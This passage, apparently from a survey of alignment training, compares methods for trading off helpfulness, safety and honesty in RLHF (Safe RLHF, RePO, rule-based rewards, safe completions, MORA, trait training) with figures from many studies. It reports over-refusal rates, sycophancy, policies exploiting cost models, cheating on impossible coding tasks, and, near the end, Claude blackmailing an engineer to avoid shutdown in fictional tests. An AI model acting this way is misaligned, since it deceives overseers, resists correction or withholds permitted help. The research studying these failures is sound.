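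Limits can also apply to goals other than harm. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, an algorithm that maximizes one objective while keeping each of the others above its own threshold. It does this by repeatedly applying a formula for the best update. Agnihotri argues that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. Safe RLHF could oscillate because λ follows a moving average of past costs, so it may fall only after the model has become too cautious and rise only after the model has become too permissive.

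### What an average limit permits

Ignoring the KL penalty, the best solution to the three-answer example under an average cost limit of zero is to give harmful help a third of the time and partial help otherwise. This meets the limit exactly and earns an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for always giving partial help. λ settles at 2/3, where the two answers tie. Lowering the limit to −0.5 makes partial help the best choice every time, but nobody knows in advance which limit will do this for thousands of different prompts.

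Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation", because very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, so the average counts as safe although the second answer is unsafe. They found the same pattern in training, where Safe RLHF lowered a small Llama 3.2 model's average cost to −6.92, but 23% of its answers still had a positive cost.

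Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so an answer earns no credit for being safer than necessary. With this change, 91.5% of the Llama model's answers had a cost of zero or less, up from 76.7% with Safe RLHF. The change also removes a cause of over-refusal. In the three-answer example, partial help and refusal now both have a penalty of zero, so partial help scores highest for any λ above 1. But this only holds if the cost model gets the sign right. If it gave partial help a cost of 0.2, refusal would score highest again once λ exceeded 5.

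Other researchers look more closely at the worst cases. Suppose 95 answers have a cost of −1 each and 5 have a cost of 10. The average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the average over the worst 5% is 10. This second average is called the conditional value-at-risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to focus RLHF on bad outcomes, though there it applies to low rewards rather than high costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's, and aims to make high-cost answers less likely.

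Safe RLHF also does not guarantee that its average limit will hold after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a version that satisfies the limit with high probability. Like the other methods, it measures safety with a cost model, so its guarantee covers the cost model's scores rather than harm itself.

### When the cost model is wrong

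In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero. In the next two rounds, the figure fell to about 85%, perhaps because the red-team prompts had become harder to judge. Reinforcement learning favours answers whose cost is underestimated, so training can make the cost model's mistakes more common in the chat model's answers. Random mistakes at the same rate might do little damage. Peng and colleagues had to choose the scale of the rewards and costs carefully, partly to stop the model from writing meaningless text that scored well on both.

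Their results may show a milder form of the problem. They used the same cost model for training and for one of their two evaluations. The cost model rated 44.0% of Alpaca's original answers as safe, while GPT-4 rated 23.7% as safe, a gap of 20 points. The gap was 39 points after Safe RLHF (90.6% and 51.2%) and 24 points after RePO (96.1% and 72.0%). The two evaluations used partly different prompts, and GPT-4 may simply be stricter, but the wider gap after Safe RLHF is what one would expect if training had exploited the cost model. Both methods also made Alpaca much safer by GPT-4's ratings.

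A developer can also apply the trade-off between reward and cost when the model writes its answers, without changing the model's weights, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does. However, an answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe can still reach the user.

### Limits on sycophancy and other unlabelled changes

Even a perfect cost model limits only the harms that its labels cover. BeaverTails has a category for misinformation about ethics, law and safety, but none for flattery or overconfidence. For a given λ, the exact solution is the usual RLHF one with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, so if two answers have the same cost, λ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a user shares a poem, and the model could reply with honest criticism or with flattery. Both are harmless and have a cost of −1, but the reward for flattery is 0.5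 higher. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of flattery to criticism by 2.7, whatever the value of λ. The same applies to a confident wrong answer about history.

Developers could give sycophancy its own labels, cost model and multiplier, much as Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty treats it as a separate cost. Dai and colleagues planned to add categories beyond helpfulness and harm. To do the same for calibration and truthfulness, though, raters would have to recognize errors they often miss in ordinary preference data.

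Another option is to limit how much the model's behaviour changes on a small set of examples. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared ways of using such examples during fine-tuning. In one experiment, on sycophancy, they trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model improved at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers that it could correct when asked neutrally. The sycophancy spread to other maths questions and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice. The result supports Bhattacharjee and colleagues' concern that a model could learn to agree in general from cases where the user was right, although this experiment used SFT rather than preference pairs.

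To prevent the spread, Azarbal and colleagues used examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities. One method mixed these examples into the training data. Another added a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on them. Ordinary RLHF also uses a KL penalty, but applies it to the model's behaviour on the training prompts.

The KL penalty gave a promising balance between maths ability and low sycophancy, though a method that altered the training gradients did best. The results varied widely across six training runs. The examples mainly prevented sycophancy on related subjects, and for problems about greatest common divisors, only corrections on that topic prevented it.

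The advantage over mixing was clearer in a second experiment, in which Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to stop the misalignment from spreading to other topics. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly worsened the model's behaviour outside medicine. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO on aligned and misaligned answers gave the best compromises between the two goals. They found that models trained on the mixture overfitted to the few examples. Mixing in a more varied set of safety examples worked better, so the poor result doesn't rule out mixing with better data.

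A KL penalty of this kind needs no cost model and can protect behaviour that is hard to score. But it keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, so if the model already flatters users, the penalty would help preserve the flattery.

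## Combining helpfulness and safety in one training reward

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and adjusts the penalty for exceeding it during training. A simpler approach scores each answer separately for helpfulness and safety, then adds the scores with fixed weights. Meta used this approach to combine helpfulness and safety scores with predicted hearts. Most research on training for several goals at once still reduces the scores to a single number in some way, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026).

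### What a weighted sum can reach

Write $h$ for an answer's helpfulness score, $s$ for its safety score and $q$ for the weight on helpfulness, between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = q\,h + (1-q)\,s$$

Each value of $q$ produces a different model. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, consists of the models that cannot improve on one score without losing on the other. Suppose a model can answer a risky question in three ways:

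| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, q = 0.3 | Reward, q = 0.5 | Reward, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The overview scores highest when $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who tried values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would get only refusals, and would see a sudden change only after raising $q$ just above 0.4. *SURF* (2026) presents a way to choose weights that spreads the resulting models evenly along the curve.

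If the overview scored only 0.4 on both scales, it would never have the highest reward, whatever the weights, because its reward would always be 0.4 and the better of the other two answers always earns at least 0.5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) criticises fixed weights for missing such points, which lie where the curve bends inward, and changes the weights during training instead.

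Missing this point doesn't lower the average scores, though, because a model that gives full instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both, which beats 0.4. Mixing answers this way fills in the dents, and *Panacea* (2024) proves that weighted sums can recover the whole curve when the set of achievable scores has no dents. A real network may not be able to reach every mixture.

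The bigger problem is that average scores can favor a model nobody wants. A chatbot that randomly gives out dangerous instructions half the time has higher average scores than one that always gives the cautious overview. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness in Safe RLHF's average limit. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that even within a single answer, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a severe violation, as happens in the table when $q$ is 0.7.

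### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta avoided adding the scores when it trained the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, the company fitted separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model might struggle to learn both. During reinforcement learning, a rule decided which of the two scores to use:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

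Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose two answers to an untagged prompt both score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.14 for safety and the other 0.16. The first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second 0.9. (Meta then rescaled these rewards before training on them.)

With this rule, helpfulness cannot make up for a violation that the safety model detects. But on Meta's safety test set, the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers, so the reward for many unsafe answers to untagged prompts would have depended on helpfulness alone. On tagged prompts, helpfulness does not affect the reward, so if a flat refusal scores 0.95 for safety and a careful, useful answer scores 0.93, training favours the refusal.

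About half of the training data for Meta's helpfulness reward model came from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. That probably explains why it scored the safer answer higher in 62.8% of Meta's safety comparisons, almost as often as the safety reward model (64.5%), whereas Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models had scored below chance on harmlessness.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

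In 2024, OpenAI tested a method that adds detailed safety rules to a helpfulness reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from helpfulness-only preference data in the strict sense, with no prompts that asked for anything unsafe. The method has four steps:

1. Break the safety policy into simple yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "provides at least part of what the user asked for".
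2. Have a language model estimate the probability that each statement is true of a given answer.
3. Write rules that rank combinations of these statements. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance.
4. Give each probability a weight, add the weighted total to the helpfulness reward, and fit the weights so that the combined reward puts example answers in the right order.

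The fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better answer's combined reward is not at least 1 point higher than the worse answer's. If the helpfulness reward model gives a bomb recipe 2 and a polite refusal −1, the rules have to give the refusal at least 4 points more than the recipe. The combined reward is still a weighted sum, but the developers choose the ranking and the fitting procedure finds the weights. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

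Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on the helpfulness data alone and with training on that data plus ordinary human safety ratings. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. An automatic grader judged the answers to a separate set of unsafe prompts from WildChat.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to unsafe WildChat prompts |
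|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The first column makes the helpful-only model look safer than it was, because the model should have refused only 70 of the 353 prompts in that test. If all the unsafe answers were to those 70 prompts, the model complied with about a third of them, which is close to the WildChat result.

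Human safety ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons, but adding them raised over-refusal from 2% to 15%. The rules avoided most of that increase while preventing most of the unsafe answers. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety ratings also reduced over-refusals by 16%. All three models performed similarly on four standard tests of general ability.

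Unlike in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning on helpfulness data alone made a medium-sized model's answers safer than after SFT. Mu and colleagues suspect that the data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. Helpfulness-only training therefore does not always make a model more harmful, but the larger helpful-only model still gave unsafe answers to about 30% of the WildChat prompts.

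### Methods that leave the balance adjustable

A developer who uses fixed reward weights has to choose the balance between helpfulness and safety before training. To offer several balances, the developer can train several models using little compute, or combine models after training.

Multi-objective DPO takes the first approach. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, first fit a reward model to harmlessness comparisons. They then run DPO on the helpfulness comparisons with a modified loss, once for each weight $q$:

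$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{q}\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]-\frac{1-q}{q}\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]\right)$$

As before, $\rho$ is an answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. With $q$ at 0.5, if the more helpful answer in a pair scores 2 points lower for safety, the loss starts at 0.13 instead of 0.69, so the model learns little from the pair. If it scores 2 points higher, the loss starts at 2.13 and the model learns more. In theory, this method produces the same best model as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

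On 10,000 BeaverTails examples, multi-objective DPO produced a trade-off curve at least as good as reinforcement learning's, and each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train instead of 13.8. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a model can become harmless simply by refusing to reply, a behavior easily learned through reinforcement learning.

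Averaging weights removes the need to train a model for every balance. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model on each reward, starting from the same pretrained network. They then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

Moving λ from 0 to 1 shifts the model from the first goal to the second without more training, so the developer can try many values and keep the best. Averaging works here because copies that start from the same pretrained network stay close enough for the points between them to work too, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense.

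In two summarisation experiments with LLaMA-7B, averaging gave a curve similar to the one from training separately on many weighted sums, though slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. One reward favoured complete summaries and the other factual ones, and the rewards in the chat experiments all measured whether an answer was adequate, so these tests did not measure the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. Goals that conflict more strongly are harder to combine. *VC-Soup* (2026) reports that directly merging models trained on inconsistent values worsens the result, and in the BeaverTails experiment averaging did worse than multi-objective DPO.

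*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to train four copies of a model: one on helpfulness comparisons, one on the same comparisons with the labels swapped, and two on harmlessness comparisons, again with original and swapped labels. Subtracting the parameters of the swapped-label helpfulness copy from those of the original-label copy gives a helpfulness vector, and the same subtraction with the harmlessness copies gives a harmlessness vector. The developer adds both vectors to the starting model, scaling each to set its strength.

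The table compares this method with two others on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness. The refusal column reports refusals of harmless factual questions.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Rewarded soups | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |

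Preference Vectors produced the most helpful model, with some loss of harmlessness. Human rankings of the answers showed the same pattern, with a larger advantage in helpfulness. The low refusal rate is probably due more to DPO than to the vectors, because when Liang and colleagues built the vectors from PPO models instead, the combined model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions.

Changing the vectors' strengths shifted helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly. A negative strength reverses a vector's effect, so anyone with the model's weights and the harmlessness vector could also make the model more harmful.

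### Safe completions

All of these methods can still teach a model to refuse too often if the safety score favours refusals. In August 2025, OpenAI described a reward based on whether the content of an answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the company's earlier method, which trained a model to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse.

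Deciding whether to refuse based on the prompt makes a model sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a user asked about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious words. The danger comes from the information itself, which both prompts requested.

Safe-completion training starts with SFT on three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

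$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy and 0 for a severe violation, with values in between for milder ones. The helpfulness score $h$ covers direct help with the task and indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative.

In the earlier example, multiplying the two scores gives a reward of zero to both full instructions (1 for helpfulness, 0 for safety) and a bare refusal (0 and 1). An overview that scores 0.4 on both scales gets 0.16, the highest reward of the three, although no weighted sum would have selected it. Alternating between instructions and refusals also gets zero, because the reward multiplies the scores for each answer separately.

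However, multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not set a strict limit on harm. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.4, while a mild violation that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45. Only a safety score of zero reduces the reward to zero no matter how helpful the answer is, so the reward for borderline answers depends heavily on how the safety model scores them.

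OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5. To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. Three to five people compared the two versions' answers to each of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
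|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Judged more helpful than the other version's answer | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining 17% or so of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe completions also cut by a third the share of answers rated clearly unsafe. When the reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion version much more often.

An automatic grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. Safety improved for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and stayed about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety information scores 2, so users with harmful intent did not necessarily get more of what they wanted.

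The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores. Safe-completion training also changed the SFT examples and what counted as a good answer. Nobody trained a third version that added the two scores instead, so the wider range of acceptable answers may have mattered more than the multiplication.

GPT-5 Thinking did even better in a similar comparison with o3. Reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. But the two models differed in many other ways.

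### The 2026 "ceiling" paper

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues offered another explanation for the trade-off: most training prompts leave room for only one goal. A request for a bomb recipe gives a model little chance to be useful and safe at once. More than 30% of the answers they sampled for such prompts received the lowest helpfulness score.

Sampling more answers did not solve the problem. When the model was trained for both goals together, increasing the samples per prompt from 16 to 64 barely changed the helpfulness win rate. When it was trained for one goal after the other, the win rate fell by about 5 points with 32 samples, then rose to 46.4% with 64, so the ceiling is less steady than the paper's explanation suggests.

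MORA changes the prompts. It finds safety prompts that the model answers unhelpfully and uses a language model to combine each one with a different kind of question. The model being trained then answers several versions of each combined prompt many times. MORA keeps the version with the largest reward gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a preference pair for DPO.

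The table gives results for Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback and a safety dataset.

| Training | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Averaged DPO models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| DPO on pairs selected from many samples | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

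MORA was best on both measures, but they use different prompts. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a set of openly dangerous instructions, while the helpfulness test, AlpacaEval, consists mostly of ordinary tasks. A model could score perfectly on both by refusing every AdvBench request and answering every ordinary one well. The results therefore show that safety training need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks, but they don't show that a model can be both fully helpful and safe on the same dangerous request.

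The combined prompts have a similar limitation. If someone asks for a bomb recipe and for help with a chemistry essay, a model can decline the first request and do the second well. The answer can be more helpful because part of the prompt is harmless, but helpfulness and safety still conflict over the recipe. Huang and colleagues also did not report testing for over-refusal on requests that merely sound dangerous, where such training might help most.

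### How much of the conflict is real

On harmless requests, helpfulness and safety don't conflict in principle, because the most helpful answer is also safe. When safety training makes a model refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, the model has mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one. Developers can avoid most of these refusals. OpenAI's rule-based rewards cut over-refusal from 15% to 3%, while the rate of disallowed content rose from zero to only 2.7%.

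For dual-use requests, part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from treating refusal as the only safe answer. Safe completions made answers to these requests both safer and slightly more helpful, so the earlier model had not reached the best possible trade-off. But some helpfulness is still lost. GPT-5 withheld the figures when asked the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, and recommended official standards and the manufacturer's data instead. A licensed professional planning a fireworks display would have found o3's answer more useful.

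If helpfulness means giving users what they ask for, as it does in BeaverTails, it unavoidably conflicts with safety when a request is openly malicious. When a user asks for a recipe for something harmful, a safer alternative can be helpful in a broader sense, but it doesn't give the user the recipe. Whether withholding the recipe counts as a drawback is a question of values, and the same model can look better or worse depending on which definition of helpfulness is used.

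Much of the trade-off in these experiments therefore comes from crude safety labels and a narrow choice of responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues argued about HH. The rest occurs mostly in requests where a detailed answer would be useful to some people but dangerous if others had it.

### Studies that also measured honesty

OpenAI's comparisons of rule-based rewards and safe completions scored safety and helpfulness but not honesty. Several of the other studies included some measure of honesty.

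Rame and colleagues used a reward for factual summaries, and Zhou and colleagues trained one set of models to avoid factual errors in long answers. Automatic reward models scored the results in both cases, so errors they missed would not have affected the scores. Multi-objective DPO improved factuality without much loss in overall preference.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 ways of merging models with three ways of mixing data, with the goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Merging generally balanced the three goals better than mixing did. Their own merging method, which filters out noisy parameter changes, beat the data mixtures by 2 to 5%.

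In a three-goal version of Huang and colleagues' experiment, MORA raised Llama 3's TruthfulQA score from 53.4% to 72.5%, while ordinary DPO reached 67.0%. Both methods used UltraFeedback, whose overlap with TruthfulQA may explain part of the gain.

Liang and colleagues provide the clearest sign of a conflict involving honesty. They trained a scoring model to reward answers that recognise the limits of the model's knowledge, then added further vectors to Llama 3.2 3B. The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised the model's honesty score from −1.58 to −1.17. Adding a vector for emotionally supportive answers lowered it to −1.86. Adding an honesty vector as well raised it to −0.07, but it reached 0.35 without the support vector.

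## Whether training against one side effect reduces the others

Failure to refuse dangerous requests, sycophancy and overconfidence could all come from a single habit of pleasing the user. A model with that habit would help with a dangerous request because the user wants help, endorse a mistake because the user believes it, and sound certain because people like certainty. If these behaviours do share that cause, training against one should also reduce the others.

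The OLMo results give some reason to doubt that training against one side effect reduces the others. Editing particular preference pairs restored many refusals, but filtering did not reduce the sycophancy that OLMo 3 had picked up from its teacher models. However, two behaviours with different causes in the data can still share a mechanism inside the model, so the idea needs a direct test.

### How closely alignment tests agree

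If one habit caused most bad behaviour, a model that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on the others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues checked this for 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, using 33 tests of sycophancy, deception, factual accuracy, harmful compliance and other behaviours. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

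The average correlation between tests was 0.107, compared with −0.019 to 0.029 for randomly shuffled scores, so the tests have something in common, but not much. Adjusting for general ability lowered the average to 0.063. The correlation is weak partly because of the tests themselves, since even two tests of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) did not agree closely. A correlation across finished models also cannot show how changing one behaviour through training affects another.

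### Less sycophancy, but hardly more refusal

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) changed how sycophantic Qwen3.5 base models were and then measured their refusals. The models had 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

The researchers first looked for a feature linked to sycophancy in each model. Each model wrote a sycophantic answer and an independent one to each of 1,400 prompts, which included bad plans, false premises and harmful requests. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then chose the feature with the largest average increase in activation from the independent answers to the sycophantic ones. In the smallest model, strengthening this feature during writing turned 87.7% of the independent answers sycophantic, and weakening it turned 57.4% of the sycophantic answers objective.

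The researchers then trained the models with SFT on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. They added the sycophancy feature to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The resulting models were less sycophantic than models trained the same way without the added feature. A model normally has to become more sycophantic to imitate sycophantic answers, but if the feature is already supplied, its weights need to change less.

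A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Let $a_0$ be the model's starting level of sycophancy, $t$ the level in the training answers and $c$ the amount supplied from outside. If $w$ is the pull of the training answers and $\rho$ the model's resistance to change, the level that remains after training is

$$a = \frac{w\,(t - c) + \rho\, a_0}{w + \rho}$$

With $a_0 = 0$, $t = 10$, $w = 3$ and $\rho = 1$, ordinary training leaves a level of 7.5. Adding 4 from outside lowers it to 4.5, and subtracting 4 raises it to 10.5. In practice, very strong additions also damaged the models' answers.

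After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts and refused 237 of 296 harmful requests. Adding the feature during training reduced sycophantic answers by 62.0%, to 131, but increased refusals by only 2.1%, to 242. In the smallest model, it reduced sycophancy by 43 percentage points but also reduced refusals by 7.1 points. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic and changed their refusals little.

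The largest model refused 263 of the requests before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that number by 26, and the intervention restored only five. Adding unrelated features could raise refusals by as much or more, so the gain may have had nothing to do with sycophancy. The original loss may also have been unrelated to sycophancy, since training on Alpaca alone can weaken refusals.

Harmful requests made up a seventh of the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to find the feature, so they selected it partly for its link to compliance. That makes its weak effect on refusals more surprising.

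### Refusing under pressure

A tendency to please might matter more when the user makes an emotional appeal. Wang and colleagues repeated the harmful requests with a short message added to each. One version of the message said that a refusal would feel like a betrayal, and every version urged the model to answer directly. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Plain requests: base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with feature added | With pressure: base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with feature added |
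|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| 9B | 87.2 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 90.9 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| 35B | 88.9 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 64.2 | 90.5 |

Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers sharply reduced the two larger models' refusals under pressure. Adding the feature during training recovered about 95% of that loss in the 35B model and 57% in the 9B model. The difference between pressured and plain requests was clearest in the 9B model, where refusals under pressure rose by 14.5 points while refusals of plain requests fell slightly.

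These models received stronger additions than the ones compared earlier, and the researchers call their revised training recipes exploratory. The researchers also did not report the effect of unrelated features under pressure, so the recovery may not be specific to sycophancy.

The base models refused more often with the added message than without it. Phrases such as "do not refuse" may have made the requests look more suspicious. If so, sycophancy training may have changed how the larger models interpreted such phrases, as well as their tendency to please the user.

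The smallest model's results also depend heavily on the strength of the addition. At a strength of 5, refusals of plain requests fell by 7.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but at 10 they rose by almost 34 points. The study therefore shows that sycophancy can fall without refusals rising, but does not rule out a method that improves both.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues took a broader approach and rewarded good behaviour directly. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about risks and fairness. A language model then wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading each answer.

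In one example, a user is writing a blog post about curcumin for Crohn's disease and cannot find a trial the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim, doesn't invent another citation, and offers only statements the user can check. An assistant trying only to be helpful might invent a convincing replacement.

The researchers replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same computing power, on ordinary data alone. The average score on new trait conversations rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

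The more important test used 53 benchmarks built independently of the training data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. Of the other nine, three became significantly worse. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gains covered sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and harmful tasks carried out with tools, so several side effects lessened together.

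The trait-trained model also expressed more doubt. When asked for a definite explanation of itchy eyes every spring, the ordinary model diagnosed hay fever, while the trait-trained model answered that hay fever was the most likely cause but that it could not be certain. This is a single example, not a measurement of calibration, although held-out scores for truthfulness and openness about uncertainty also rose.

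### What the controls rule out

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the conversations, which were difficult ones about honesty and risk, or from how OpenAI graded them. They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. None of ten representative benchmarks improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait rewards, so the conversations evidently taught the model little about honesty or risk when the reward measured only helpfulness.

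Two other controls varied the subject matter. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health benchmarks. A model trained on the traits in health conversations alone improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks and declined significantly on one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, but its 3.7-point gain on a general test of misalignment was not significant.

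Some of the gains came from the trait-trained model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment benchmarks, and by 33 percentage points on a test of emotional reliance. On prompts that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks. In everyday chats, refusals were still rare but almost doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%, and some of the new ones were probably unnecessary.

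The model might also have learned to recognise tests. It improved on 14 of the 16 benchmarks built from real user data, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap is a reason not to expect the full 9.1 points in ordinary use, although the real-data benchmarks may have had less room for improvement.

The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When a prompt told it to act as a poor medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. It also stayed better aligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but in that test the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

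### Anthropic's mixed evidence

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the success of training depended on what the examples taught. They studied fictional situations in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three tests.

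Training the model on about 10,000 very similar situations, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Selecting the training answers with the preference model used for Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, and the researchers suspect that the preference model was poorly suited to judging proper behaviour in such situations. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

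A dataset even less similar to the test worked better still. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice without having to act itself. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and the model also did better on a separate audit of its general behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

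In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

The same research contains examples of poor generalization. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, and it had not prepared Claude 4 to act safely as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

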